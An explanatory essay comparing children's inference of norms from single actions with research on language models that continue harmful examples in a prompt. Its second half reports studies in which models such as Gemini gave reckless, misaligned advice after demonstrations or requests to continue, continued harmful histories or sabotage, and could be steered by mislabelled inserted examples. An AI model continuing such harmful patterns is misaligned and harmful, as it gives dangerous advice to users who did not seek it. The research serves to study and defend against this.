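Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023), in *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms*, compare an expectation about what people will do to a weather forecast. If the forecast predicts rain and it stays dry, the forecast was wrong. But when someone breaks a norm, the person is at fault. They add that a norm applies to everyone in the relevant situation, and only in that situation. For example, players may use their hands in handball but not in football.

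### Why psychologists study protest

Copying is weak evidence that a child has understood a norm, because children also copy to please adults or avoid a telling-off. Schmidt and Rakoczy give the example of a toddler who pushes a pawn one square forward. The move is legal in chess, but the toddler isn't following the rules. Researchers can ask older children whether an action is okay, but this doesn't work with very young ones. Researchers can also measure how long infants look at an event, but an infant may stare because the event seems wrong or merely because it is unexpected.

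Psychologists watch what a child does when somebody else doesn't follow the example. A child who objects, even though she loses nothing by it, seems to think that the example applies to other people too. A child's silence is much weaker evidence of what she thinks, since she may be shy.

Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello introduced this method in 2008 with two- and three-year-olds. *Young children's protest* (Brandl, Esken and colleagues, 2015) describes the procedure. An adult showed the child two ways of moving a block across a board. She called one "daxing" and said of the other, "Oops! This is not how daxing goes!" A hand puppet named Max then announced that he was going to dax, and did the action she had called a mistake. Other children saw the same two actions without any mention of a game, and Max told them only that he would show them something.

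The children protested more when Max played the game wrong than when he did the same thing outside the game, and the effect was clearer in the three-year-olds. Some said things like "No, it doesn't go like this". But the adult had told them which action was a mistake, so they were enforcing a rule they had heard in words. They might not have inferred a rule from the action alone.

### A familiar action and an improvised one

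In *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) had 64 three-year-olds each watch a man do four odd things with unfamiliar objects. No adult named the actions or called anything right or wrong. In one task, the man put a block on a polystyrene board and pushed it with a suction head until it fell into a gutter at the end.

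For half of the children, the man took the objects from his own box and handled them as if he knew exactly what to do. For the others, he came across a strange box, said "Huh, what's that?" and shrugged after each step, as if he were making it up. He performed the same action without difficulty in both cases. The researchers also varied whether he addressed the child. He either sat at the child's table, used her name and made eye contact three times, or was a stranger at another table who never looked at her. This gave four groups of 16 children.

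The child then had a turn with the objects. Then Max, who had been "asleep", tilted the board to get the block into the gutter. The researchers counted in how many of the four tasks the child clearly objected. Objections included phrases like "You must use this!", plain commands, pointing at the piece Max had left out, and telling on him.

Children objected on an average of 2.47 tasks when the man had seemed familiar with the objects, compared with 1.13 when he had seemed to improvise. This is a big effect, about as large as the typical spread of scores within each group. Whether he had addressed the child made no difference (p = .93). The table shows how many children in each group objected at least once.

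| The man's manner | Addressed the child | Ignored the child |
|---|---|---|
| Seemed familiar with the objects | 15 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Seemed to improvise | 9 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

These results count against one part of Csibra and Gergely's theory of natural pedagogy. The theory holds that children treat what follows as general knowledge because of signals such as eye contact and hearing their name. But the children generalised just as readily from a stranger who ignored them.

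The children had also copied the man more faithfully when he seemed to know what he was doing than when he seemed to be improvising (2.56 tasks against 1.75), so they might have objected only because Max did something different from what they had just done themselves. To check this, Schmidt and colleagues looked separately at the tasks on which children had copied the whole action. Children objected on 70 per cent of these after the familiar-looking performance and on 42 per cent after the improvised one. Where they had copied only part of the action, the figures were 48 and 16 per cent. Copying does not account for the effect, although it seems to be connected with protest. Children didn't copy the man at all on 20 tasks, and they objected on only one of these.

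It is less clear why the children objected to about a quarter of Max's departures from an improvised action. Before the main tasks, Max had tried to push a ball through a hole with his nose and to draw with the wrong end of a pencil, and the adults had encouraged the children to correct him. All four groups had this experience, so it can't explain the differences between them, but it may have made every child more critical of Max. Schmidt and colleagues also suggest that young children might assume that a rule exists until they learn otherwise.

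### A snail shell from a rubbish bag

In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) gave three-year-olds even less reason to suspect a rule. As Schmidt and Rakoczy describe it, the children happened to see a stranger pull junk out of a rubbish bag and do something pointless with it, such as pushing a damaged snail shell forward with a piece of wood. The children copied the action and protested when someone else later used the junk differently. They did not treat the action as a rule if the stranger had made it look like an accident.

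One performance by one person was therefore enough, provided it looked intentional, even without teaching, normative language or any sign that the action was customary. This fits the 2011 results, in which the improvising man also acted on purpose and 17 of the 32 children who watched him objected at least once. Schmidt, Butler and colleagues call three-year-olds "promiscuous normativists", meaning they move too easily from what someone did to what everyone ought to do.

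Like a learner who has seen one Dalmatian, the children had a single example that fit several explanations. The stranger might have pushed the shell because he felt like it, because he always does, or because that is how people do it. The children acted as if the third were true. They also had no earlier examples to weigh against this one, since nobody has an established way of using a broken snail shell. A child who has often seen people use spoons would presumably need to see more than one odd use to change her mind about how spoons are used.

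### What teaching adds

The adult's attention made no difference in the 2011 experiment, but that experiment measured only how children reacted to one puppet. In *Young children use pedagogical cues to modulate the strength of normative inferences*, Butler, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) tested how long children would defend a rule if nobody else followed it. Forty-eight three-year-olds watched an adult do two new actions, which she always named ("Now I'm daxing"). She either demonstrated them for the child, making eye contact and using the child's name, or did them alone at another table. Then a puppet did the action differently, and four more puppets did it the same way as the first puppet.

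Children in both groups protested, but those given a demonstration kept protesting longer as one puppet after another ignored the adult's example. Butler and colleagues conclude that children can infer a norm without being taught, but that teaching strengthens the inference.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how both findings can be true. Suppose each puppet that does things its own way halves the odds that there is a rule. A child who starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a rule will reach even odds after two puppets. A child whose starting odds are raised to 16 to 1 by teaching will reach even odds after four. Both children have good reason to object to the first puppet, so an experiment with only one puppet might find no difference between them.

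### Neighborhood X

The puppet studies used arbitrary actions with strange objects. In *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025) studied behaviour that children already had opinions about, such as littering. They separated two questions that the puppet studies combine: what people in a place usually do, and what the child thinks is acceptable.

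The 99 participants were nine to eleven years old and lived in the Boston area. Each took an online tour of "Neighborhood X", a slideshow of 11 everyday situations. Fifty children saw considerate residents, who put litter in the bin, returned dropped money and cleaned graffiti off a wall. The other 49 saw the same actors drop litter, pocket the money and spray the graffiti.

The children then estimated how many residents would do each of five things. Three of these had not appeared in the slideshow: recycling, helping an elderly neighbour with groceries, and keeping a parcel meant for another household. Children who had seen the inconsiderate version expected about half of the residents to behave badly and only a minority to behave well. The other group thought the residents were slightly better than their own neighbours. The two groups also differed sharply in what they expected for the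 three unseen behaviours, so the children had inferred more about the place than the pictures showed.

The slideshow also affected how much the children gave. Each child divided 13 quarters between herself and an anonymous child from Neighborhood X. The median gift was six quarters after the considerate slideshow and five after the other. The odds of giving less were 3.42 times as high in the second group (95 per cent confidence interval 1.64 to 7.15). At that ratio, if half of the first group gave less than a certain amount, about 77 per cent of the second group would.

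The considerate slideshow did not make children more generous than they had been in an earlier game with a child from their own neighbourhood (odds ratio 0.93, interval 0.39 to 2.25). But 72 of the 99 children had given away at least six of their 13 quarters in that game, so they could not have given more without giving away over half.

At the end, the children could help the researchers by turning up to 20 words into code. Neither the slideshow nor the children's view of Neighborhood X predicted how many words they coded, but their view of their own neighbourhood did, with about 20 per cent more words for each standard deviation. Schroeder and colleagues take this as evidence that the change was limited to Neighborhood X. Repeating the game with a child from the participant's own neighbourhood would have been a better test, because helping researchers with a code differs from sharing coins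 in more ways than location.

The children's own standards were also about as strict after the slideshow as before it, judging by how they rated each of the five behaviours from "Never OK" to "Always OK". They had learned what people in Neighborhood X do, and partly adapted to it, without deciding that littering was fine. However, nearly all of them gave very similar answers from the start, which makes a small change hard to detect. The question also didn't mention a place, so they couldn't say that littering was acceptable in Neighborhood X.

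The children may have given less for other reasons. The inconsiderate slideshow made children sadder, and sadder children gave fewer quarters, although sadness no longer predicted giving once the researchers controlled for beliefs about the residents. Some children may have wanted to punish the residents or seen them as outsiders. The sample was mostly white and well off, and the researchers had not registered their plans in advance.

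These children seem to have done the opposite of the three-year-olds, who turned a single action into a rule for everyone. Age may be part of the reason, but so may the subject, since children have firm opinions about litter and none about snail shells. Generosity also means giving something up, and one person's example may not be enough to change how generous a child is. Schroeder and colleagues cite experiments in which children aged four to eight shared more after seeing two or three people share, but not after seeing one person do it several times.

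### Other explanations of protest

Protest is good evidence of a norm only if children don't protest for other reasons. Brandl and colleagues point out three such reasons in the 2008 experiment. Max said that he would dax and then did something else, so the children may have objected to the mismatch. They may have been trying to help because they thought he couldn't manage the right action. Or they may have minded that he disobeyed the adult.

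The first of these is close to word learning, because "daxing" was a new word. A child who says "That's not daxing!" may be correcting Max's vocabulary, just as she would if he called a cat a dog. *Developing an Understanding of Social Norms and Games* (2014) raises a related objection, that the rules that define a game are not social norms, so experiments with games provide limited evidence about how children come to understand such norms. The 2011 experiment avoids the problem with words, because nobody named the actions and Max said only that it was his turn with the objects.

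A 2013 experiment by Tuncgenc and colleagues with Turkish toddlers supports the second explanation. In one condition, the puppet couldn't use the stick because his hands were tied. He tried twice, said he couldn't hold it, did the other action instead and announced that he had daxed. The children offered him more help than they offered a puppet who simply did the wrong thing, but they used just as much normative language. Phrases like "You must play it like this" may therefore be advice as well as criticism.

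Disobedience is harder to rule out. Brandl and colleagues think the 2011 results may even support it, because a man who acts confidently could seem to be showing what he wants others to do. But half of the children who saw him act confidently were watching a stranger who took no notice of them or Max, which gave them little reason to see him as an authority.

Brandl and colleagues conclude that protest alone isn't enough to show that a child understands norms. The evidence is stronger when children protest selectively. Schmidt and Rakoczy describe an experiment in which an actor's behavior didn't match what a speaker had said, and three-year-olds had to work out who was at fault. If the speaker had said what the actor was doing and got it wrong, the children corrected the speaker. If the speaker had told the actor to do something and he didn't do it, they corrected the actor. The mismatch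 was similar in both cases, so a child who noticed only the mismatch would have had no reason to correct different people.

In an experiment by Schmidt et al. (2013), three-year-olds also defended someone who was entitled to use an object, or to play a game in the usual way, against an unjustified objection. In a 2012 study listed by Brandl and colleagues, three-year-olds enforced the rules of a game only on members of their own group, but objected to harmful behaviour by anyone. If they had merely disliked seeing a game played differently, an outsider's mistake should have bothered them just as much, unless they already expected outsiders to play differently.

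### Heyes's case against a dedicated norm psychology

If three-year-olds do understand norms, they may have learned to, but many researchers believe that people evolved mental machinery specifically for norms. *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* calls this machinery a "norm system" that picks up the local community's norms and motivates people to obey and enforce them. Supporters argue that every society has norms, that norms matter for survival, that children enforce them early, and that people follow them even when they have nothing to gain.

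Heyes (2023) argues in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* that the importance of norms, their similarity across societies and children's early grasp of them do not show that the psychological machinery behind them is innate. Reading is important too, but it is too recent to have evolved. Societies that face similar problems may find similar solutions. An early ability is evidence of innateness only if children have had no chance to learn it, and three-year-olds have already had plenty of praise, scolding and overheard remarks about other people's behaviour. People can even learn to follow a norm for its own sake. If adults always smile at a child who stands up when they enter a room, she may come to enjoy standing up.

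She also argues that people confuse what is common with what is right more than they would if they had a specialised system for norms. In one study she cites, children aged four to thirteen learned that a group usually listened to a certain kind of music. They disapproved of a member who preferred another kind, and gave reasons such as "that's not allowed". Schmidt and Rakoczy interpret similar results in the opposite way. They see the same eagerness to find norms in the snail shell experiment and in children who hear that most "Hibbles" wear red and conclude that a new Hibble should too. The results are consistent with both views.

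Heyes proposes instead that young children rely on general learning processes they share with other animals, and that conversation with parents, teachers and friends later teaches them to think explicitly about what people may and must do. She calls this explicit thinking a "cognitive gadget" because people pass it on through culture rather than genes.

This leads Heyes to a much simpler explanation of protest. A child has just seen an adult do something, so the action is familiar, and people and animals tend to like what is familiar. When the puppet does something else, the surprise is unpleasant. Adults have also rewarded the child for copying them, and she now expects to miss out on that reward. She has learned that "pushy words" such as "No!", "Stop!" and "must" make others change what they are doing, so she uses them. Heyes finds this more plausible than a real grasp of norms, because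 one action by one person gives a child no evidence that a norm exists.

Familiarity alone can't explain the 2011 results. All the children had seen the same action the same number of times, but they protested more than twice as often if the man had seemed to know what he was doing. Heyes allows for this by suggesting that adults have rewarded children for copying people who act without hesitation. The same idea would explain why children ignored the accident with the junk. But it depends on what adults had rewarded in the past, which none of these experiments measured.

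To test her account, Heyes proposes rewarding children for doing the opposite of what an adult does. If she is right, the children should then protest when a puppet copies the adult correctly. She also proposes making the puppet's alternative as familiar as the original action, which should reduce protest if surprise is the cause. But if children become familiar with the alternative by watching other people do it, they also get evidence that there is no rule against it. Each new puppet in Butler's experiment had both effects, so a child who stopped protesting may have been getting used to the alternative or changing her mind about the rule.

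Schmidt and Rakoczy's evidence that children choose whom to correct, and when, is the best reply to the idea that protest is only a reaction to surprise. It doesn't answer Heyes's other claim, that children could acquire this ability without a dedicated system. A common objection to that claim is that if understanding norms helped people survive, natural selection should have favoured children who needed less and less experience to develop it, until it became innate. Heyes answers that there would have been little selection pressure for this if children could already learn norms easily and reliably from those around them. She adds that research on fear supports this view. Snakes attract people's attention more than flowers do, probably for genetic reasons, but people learn to fear either by the same process.

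If she is right, a learner could come to treat examples as rules without any evolved machinery for norms. A language model, which has no such machinery, might therefore pick up the habit from its training.

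## When models take examples as behaviour to continue

A three-year-old is more likely to treat an odd action as a rule if the person doing it seems to know what he is doing. Researchers can test whether language models respond to anything similar by keeping the examples in a prompt the same and changing only how the prompt presents them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with examples of bad advice in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*. They chose bad advice because a few examples of it can change how some models answer questions on unrelated subjects.

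### Emergent misalignment

Researchers call this spread from narrow bad examples to broad bad behaviour "emergent misalignment". Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident, as Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recount in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. After they fine-tuned models to write code with security holes, the models gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Other researchers got similar results by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports.

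Afonin and colleagues later found the same effect with examples in a prompt, without fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues noticed that such prompts contained harmful text and also set it out as a series of requests and responses, ending with an empty response for the model to fill in. The model might have misbehaved because of the harmful text, or because the layout led it to continue in the same way.

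### The same advice in two framings

Liu and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities with an experiment on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They drew ten sets of eight harmful answers about finance and ten sets of eight about extreme sports, with no overlap between sets. In the demonstration framing, each answer followed the question that had prompted it, and the prompt ended with a new question and a blank response for the model to complete. In the document framing, the same eight answers appeared word for word as excerpts to consult, without their questions.

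The new questions were a standard set of 64, on subjects from philosophy and creative writing to making money quickly. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Incoherent replies stayed in the total and counted as not misaligned.

| Questions | Subject of the examples | Misaligned after demonstrations | Misaligned after documents |
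|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 | Finance | 30.6% | 0.6% |
| All 64 | Sports | 32.3% | 0.8% |
| 35 unrelated questions | Finance | 28.6% | 1.1% |
| 35 unrelated questions | Sports | 31.4% | 1.4% |

On the full set, the framing made a difference of 30 to 32 percentage points. One question came from someone who felt isolated after moving abroad. After the demonstrations, the model recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home. After the documents, it suggested learning a few phrases of the language and gradually getting to know people.

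The gap appeared in every set of examples, so the result doesn't depend on one unlucky choice. It ranged from 11 to 41 points across the ten finance sets and from 20 to 44 across the ten sports sets. If framing made no difference, each set would be equally likely to show a gap in either direction, and the chance of all ten sets on a topic agreeing would be 2 in 1,024.

The researchers got the 35 unrelated questions by removing every question close to money, physical danger, health, crime or a personal crisis. They sorted the questions by wording, without looking at the replies. Some of the remaining questions were near copies of one another, so the researchers also grouped them into 16 families and weighted each family equally, which left gaps of 27 to 28 points. With 35 new questions and four different layouts, the gaps were 51 to 68 points. The new questions came from tests designed to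 bring out bad traits, which helps explain the larger gaps.

Two people also labelled 320 of the replies without knowing which framing had produced them, and a third settled their six disagreements. After demonstrations, they judged 31 per cent of the finance replies and 26 per cent of the sports replies misaligned. After documents, they judged none of the finance replies and 1 per cent of the sports replies misaligned. The gap was therefore not caused by using one model to judge another.

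The subject of the examples did matter. In smaller tests, demonstrations of false beliefs raised misaligned replies by about 16 points compared with documents, but bad medical advice had hardly any effect.

### Which part of the framing matters

The two framings differed in several ways, such as their headings and whether they included the original questions. Liu and colleagues therefore presented the same eight financial answers in eight ways and collected 128 replies to each version.

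| How the prompt presented the answers | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations, ending with an open response | 37.5% |
| Documents to consult | 0% |
| The same documents without a heading | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as negative examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| A log of an assistant's past responses | 3.9% |
| The same log, with a request to continue in the same way | 52.3% |
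| Documents, with the same request | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer layout had almost no effect when a label presented the answers as mistakes or as someone else's. Labelling them as an assistant's past responses also had little effect unless the prompt asked the model to continue. When it did, the model gave misaligned replies most of the time, even with the documents.

Asking the model to continue in the same way did not cause misaligned replies by itself. To test this, the researchers wrote safe advice on the same subjects, matched each piece to the length of its harmful counterpart within two words, and tried both kinds with the 35 unrelated questions. With the request included, 54.3 per cent of replies were misaligned after the harmful advice, for both finance and sports, and none were after the safe advice.

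They next used real conversation histories to test whether the source of the text mattered. In one version, the harmful answers were the assistant's own earlier turns, and in the other, a software tool had returned them. The table shows misaligned replies from Gemini and xAI's Grok 4.1.

| Model and subject | Assistant's turns, no request | Assistant's turns, with request | Tool output, no request | Tool output, with request |
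|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, finance | 4.8% | 52.4% | 0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok, finance | 0% | 35.2% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Grok, sports | 0% | 19.0% | 0% | 1.9% |

Gemini continued the pattern about equally often from either source, while Grok rarely did so when it came from a tool. The difference in Grok is large, but the researchers' strictest statistical test leaves some doubt about it (p = .094 for finance and .063 for sports). The figures for Gemini are probably too low. A person checked 11 of its replies to prompts with the request and found all 11 misaligned, but the judging model had flagged only two.

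The assistant's own turns had surprisingly little effect without a request. On the same 35 questions, the demonstrations had produced misaligned replies more than half the time. This may be because people normally write a series of worked examples to show a model how to respond, whereas earlier turns only record what happened.

Finally, Liu and colleagues tried to prevent the effect by adding a system message, which is where a developer puts instructions that should take priority over the user's. It marked the harmful text as untrusted evidence, while the user's message stayed the same. In each of four tests, misaligned replies fell from between 40 and 56 per cent to none out of 105. In a separate check, the model could still find and copy a code from the untrusted text, so it hadn't stopped using the text altogether. But the system message changed both the label on the text and the priority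 of the instructions, so either change could explain the drop. The researchers also tried it only against fixed attacks, and someone who adapted the attack to the system message might still get past it.

### Which models continue the pattern

The main figures come from Gemini 3.1 Pro, an unusually susceptible model. *AM-Bench* (2026), a separate test of how AI agents behave under threats and temptations, found that it had the highest average rate of misaligned behaviour among ten models, at 62.1 per cent. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, Grok gave misaligned replies 10.9 per cent of the time after demonstrations of financial advice and never after documents. Kimi K2.5 showed a small effect with false beliefs and almost none with finance.

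GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned replies with either framing, but the researchers tested them on only 16 questions, with 32 replies per condition. A model that gave misaligned replies 5 per cent of the time would still have about a one in five chance of producing none in 32. Several older Qwen and Mistral models also showed no consistent gap between the framings, even with up to 128 examples, and mostly refused or became incoherent.

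More examples didn't make Gemini more misaligned either. It gave misaligned replies about 40 per cent of the time after two, four or eight financial examples, but only 8 per cent after 64, as it refused more often. Bigelow and colleagues, by contrast, measured a sudden shift towards a persona as examples accumulated. Liu and colleagues used only one set of examples for this test, so the particular examples or the length of the prompt could explain the drop.

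A model that ignores bad demonstrations may still continue bad behaviour when asked. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave 17 models short scenarios in which three harmful actions had already taken place. Each model then chose one of four next steps, two safe and two harmful. With a neutral instruction, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 made no harmful choices in 100 scenarios. With one added sentence requiring them to stay consistent with the history, they chose a harmful step 91 to 98 per cent of the time. When the same sentence followed a safe history, none of the 17 models chose a harmful step more than 8 per cent of the time.

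This experiment measured whether models continue a harmful course in the same situation, so it isn't evidence of emergent misalignment. It does show that GPT-5.5's good result with demonstrations may not extend to an explicit request, a case Liu and colleagues didn't test on that model. The exact rates are uncertain because Rodríguez Salgado took one reply per scenario with reasoning switched off. Opus 4.7 chose harmful steps 91 per cent of the time in one run and about 70 per cent in another with the same kind of history. In a more realistic test of agents, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that four Claude models continued sabotage already begun in their history in 0 to 7 per cent of cases.

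As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published results from repeating Liu and colleagues' experiment on newer models. The nearest recent evidence comes from fine-tuning. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that, of eight models with downloadable weights, the two newest, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least susceptible. But there was no consistent trend by release date, and the fine-tuning method may have had little effect on the Qwen model in the first place.

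### What children and models have in common

In the 2011 experiment by Schmidt and colleagues, children were more likely to defend the same action when the man seemed familiar with the objects. Gemini received the same eight answers in both framings but followed them mainly when the prompt presented them as the way to respond. In both experiments, how an example was presented strongly affected what the learner did with it.

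The cues were different, though, because the man never asked the children to do anything. For a model, the closest equivalent is probably a record of an assistant's earlier replies with no request to continue, and this had little effect on Gemini or Grok. The models needed either an explicit request or a layout that people usually use to show how to respond.

Children also seem readier than models to assume there is a rule. Some objected even when the man had seemed to be improvising, whereas documents led Gemini to misbehave about 1 per cent of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the children had no reason to reject a harmless way of moving a block, while developers train models not to give dangerous advice.

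The studies also measured different things. Liu and colleagues write that a cue to continue makes the behaviour "locally normative", but they observed only the model's own behaviour, which corresponds to children's copying rather than their protest. A test closer to the protest experiments would give a model the reckless demonstrations and then ask it to review a colleague's careful advice. If the model criticised the advice as too careful, that would be better evidence that it treated recklessness as a standard.

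It is also hard to find an effect this broad in the studies of children. After eight examples of bad financial advice, Gemini gave bad advice about loneliness to someone who had nothing to do with the examples. The children in the 2011 study used an action only in the task where they had seen it. The children who toured Neighborhood X are a closer parallel because they expected kinds of bad behaviour they hadn't seen, but their own standards hardly changed.

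### Ordinary instruction following

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their results could have a simpler explanation, which is that the models were following instructions. A model that follows instructions will produce harmful replies when told to continue harmful advice and safe replies when told to continue safe advice. This accounts for every condition with an explicit request. The demonstrations contained no such request, but their layout may work as an instruction because models have processed many prompts in which worked examples show what the user wants. Grok's results also fit if it was trained to give less weight to instructions about text from tools.

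The children may also have been enforcing what the man seemed to want, as Brandl and colleagues suggested, but they protested just as much when he had ignored them. The experiments on Gemini include no comparable result to rule out instruction following.

The researchers also searched the internal activity of gpt-oss-20B, a smaller OpenAI model, for a pattern specific to continuing harmful advice. They found one, but strengthening or weakening it didn't reliably change the model's behaviour, so it doesn't show what causes the effect.

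### Does emergent misalignment need a special explanation?

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training examples, whereas some researchers attribute it to the model acquiring an evil persona. Li's team fine-tuned models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations of model and data. They averaged the hidden states that each model had produced for the training prompts before fine-tuning, then measured how far the hidden state for each test question was from this average.

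The closer a question was to the training prompts, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The average rank correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance grew. For the models without fine-tuning, it was only −0.07. Li and colleagues used the original models to calculate the distances, so the distances can be used to predict what fine-tuning will do. The predictions are less precise for individual answers, because they averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported each model's best-performing layer.

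They also rewrote bad advice as code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content, which reduced misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similar sensitivity to superficial features. A few good examples seemed to cure fine-tuned models almost immediately, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. If a model simply switched to an evil persona, it would be surprising if length or format mattered so much.

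This is good evidence that misalignment from fine-tuning depends on the data in fairly ordinary ways. Distance predicts which questions will get harmful answers, but it doesn't fully explain why training on insecure code leads to harmful answers about anything else.

The argument is also weaker for examples in a prompt. Li and colleagues put eight demonstrations of evil answers in the prompts of four models, and harmfulness no longer fell with distance. The correlation averaged +0.43 and ranged from about zero to +0.77. They take this as further evidence that fine-tuning doesn't simply produce an evil persona. However, the demonstrations answered eight broad questions, whereas Liu and colleagues' financial advice examples were narrow. Li and colleagues also appear to have measured distance from the insecure code, which these prompts didn't contain. A fair test would use narrow examples and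 measure distance from them.

Liu and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of what such a test might find. Removing all the questions close to finance, danger or health lowered the rate after financial demonstrations only from 30.6 to 28.6 per cent. The effect therefore didn't weaken much as the subject changed, although questions on different subjects can still have similar hidden states.

Another ordinary explanation treats in-context learning as inference. Eight reckless answers are evidence that the prompt calls for financial advice and also for a reckless adviser, who would be reckless about loneliness too. Labelling the answers as mistakes removes the evidence for a reckless adviser. This explanation would make emergent misalignment unsurprising in principle, but a developer couldn't use it to predict that Gemini would be affected and GPT-5.5 would not.

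### Harmless styles and habits

Developers train models to avoid harmful behaviour, so harmless conventions may carry over more easily. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) tested this with conversations that one model began and another continued. A program trained to recognise which model had written a text, called a classifier, was applied to the second model's replies. The first model's earlier replies raised the log odds that the classifier assigned to the first model by an average of 6.5, which multiplies the odds by more than 600.

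The second model was imitating style without being asked to. Rewording the earlier replies removed much of the effect, and rewriting them in a third model's style made the new replies more like that model's. Harmful advice in the assistant's earlier turns hardly affected Gemini without a request, so models seem to need less encouragement to imitate style. But a classifier can detect very slight changes, while Liu and colleagues counted only seriously bad replies. Recent models also differed widely when they continued other models' conversations. Claude Sonnet 5.5 shifted by 4.0 and GPT-6.1 Sol by 0.2, compared with 6.8 to 12.9 for smaller models with downloadable weights.

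Models can also pick up working habits from each other. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, switched models partway through tasks such as online shopping. A small model that normally searched with a few words wrote more detailed searches after receiving a larger model's history. The larger model checked its work less often after receiving the small model's history. Replacing the full history with a summary greatly reduced this imitation. A summary records what happened without showing how the other model worked, much as a document presents advice without demonstrating how to reply. But it also loses useful information, and the small model's average success rate fell from 28.6 to 14.7 per cent when it received a summary of the larger model's work.

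The layout of harmless examples can matter even when their content stays the same. In *Measured or Real?* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B answered about 88 per cent of simple science questions correctly without examples. When two solved examples were put in the same message as the question, its score fell to between 37 and 78 per cent, depending on the wording. When the same examples appeared as earlier turns in a chat, it scored about 89 per cent. Another small model, Falcon3-3B, scored about the same with either layout.

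The word "example" can also make a model less likely to accept a claim. In *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Li and Liu (2026) put a wrong answer before each of 500 multiple-choice questions and changed only its label. GPT-5.5 gave that wrong answer 95.6 per cent of the time when the label was "instruction", 80.2 per cent when it was "reference" and 11.4 per cent when it was "example". Without a label, the figure was 72.4 per cent.

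This can be reconciled with Liu and colleagues' finding that examples had the most influence, because an example of how to reply is meant to be copied, while the answer in an example need not be the answer to the current question. Zhu and colleagues also found that the gap was much smaller when the wrong answer appeared in a short passage, and that GPT-5.5 ignored wrong answers to arithmetic problems that it had to work out step by step.

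The summaries in *New Model, Old Habits* changed both what information the model had and how it was presented. Zhu and colleagues varied the framing of facts rather than of style. A closer parallel to Liu and colleagues' experiment would show a model the same short, friendly replies either as demonstrations or as documents, then measure the length and tone of what it wrote.

Two studies of programming suggest that written instructions help models follow a convention. *Show and Tell* (2025) reports that examples of compact code made a model's first program shorter, but the program then grew as much in later turns as it did without examples. The effect of written instructions lasted better, and combining instructions with examples worked best. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents on 40 small projects in which the existing code followed one convention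 and an instruction file specified another. The agents tended to follow the file, and the researchers' remedy was a one-sentence instruction to follow the code when the two disagreed.

The shop owner wants the model to copy the length and tone of her two replies, but she doesn't want it to refund everyone. She could present the replies as examples of style only and state the refund policy in a separate instruction that takes priority over them. She could then ask for two replies to the customer with the lamp, one with the examples presented as demonstrations and one with them presented as records of past cases, and compare the tone and the decision.

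## Deliberately misleading examples and trust in sources

Whoever writes part of a prompt can also label it. An outsider who got bad examples into the shop's prompt could label them "How we reply to customers". Children face a similar problem. Most of what adults tell them is true, but now and then an adult is mistaken or lying, and a child often can't check.

### Speakers who get names wrong

In 2001, Sabbagh and Baldwin tested whether three- and four-year-olds consider what a speaker knows. The children learned a new word better from someone who seemed to know what the object was called than from someone who seemed not to.

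Koenig and Harris followed in 2005 with a study of speakers who made mistakes. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes the usual form of this test. A child watches two people name familiar objects, one always correctly and the other always incorrectly. Both then give information about something new, and the experimenter sees whose information the child accepts. In Koenig and Harris's experiment, four-year-olds favoured the person who had been right, but three-year-olds did not do so reliably. Both age groups preferred a speaker who knew the names of things to one who admitted that she didn't.

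Even two-year-olds can be selective in a simpler test. *Knowing How You Know* describes an experiment by Koenig and Woodward in which 24-month-olds met one speaker, who named familiar objects either correctly or incorrectly and then taught them a new word for an object. A second person later asked for that object by its new name. Only the children whose teacher had been accurate chose it more often than chance. Because a different person made the request, the test measured whether children expected others to use the word too.

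The other children may have ignored what the inaccurate speaker said. *24-Month-Olds’ Selective Learning Is Not an All-or-None Phenomenon* discusses another possibility, which Sabbagh and Shafman call gating. A child may remember that a particular person called the thing a "blicket" without accepting "blicket" as its name. The child could then still understand that person, but wouldn't expect anyone else to use the word.

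### Confidence against accuracy

Children respond to more than accuracy. From about age four, they also tend to trust people who are older, stronger, nicer or more familiar, though none of these qualities guarantees that a person is right.

Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014), in *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, tested what happens when confidence and accuracy conflict. They showed 48 four- and five-year-olds videos of two women talking about familiar animals. One woman was right but hesitant, shrugging and saying "I guess" as she stated that whales live in the water. The other confidently said that they live in the ground. After four such animals, the women disagreed about four unfamiliar ones, such as a lanternfish, with the first woman still hesitant and the second still confident. Another 48 children saw only this second part.

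Children who knew nothing about the women's accuracy sided with the confident one 59 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for those who had seen her make four mistakes. The difference came mainly from the older children. The younger half of the group, aged up to five years and one month, sided with her 49 per cent of the time, and the older half 32 per cent.

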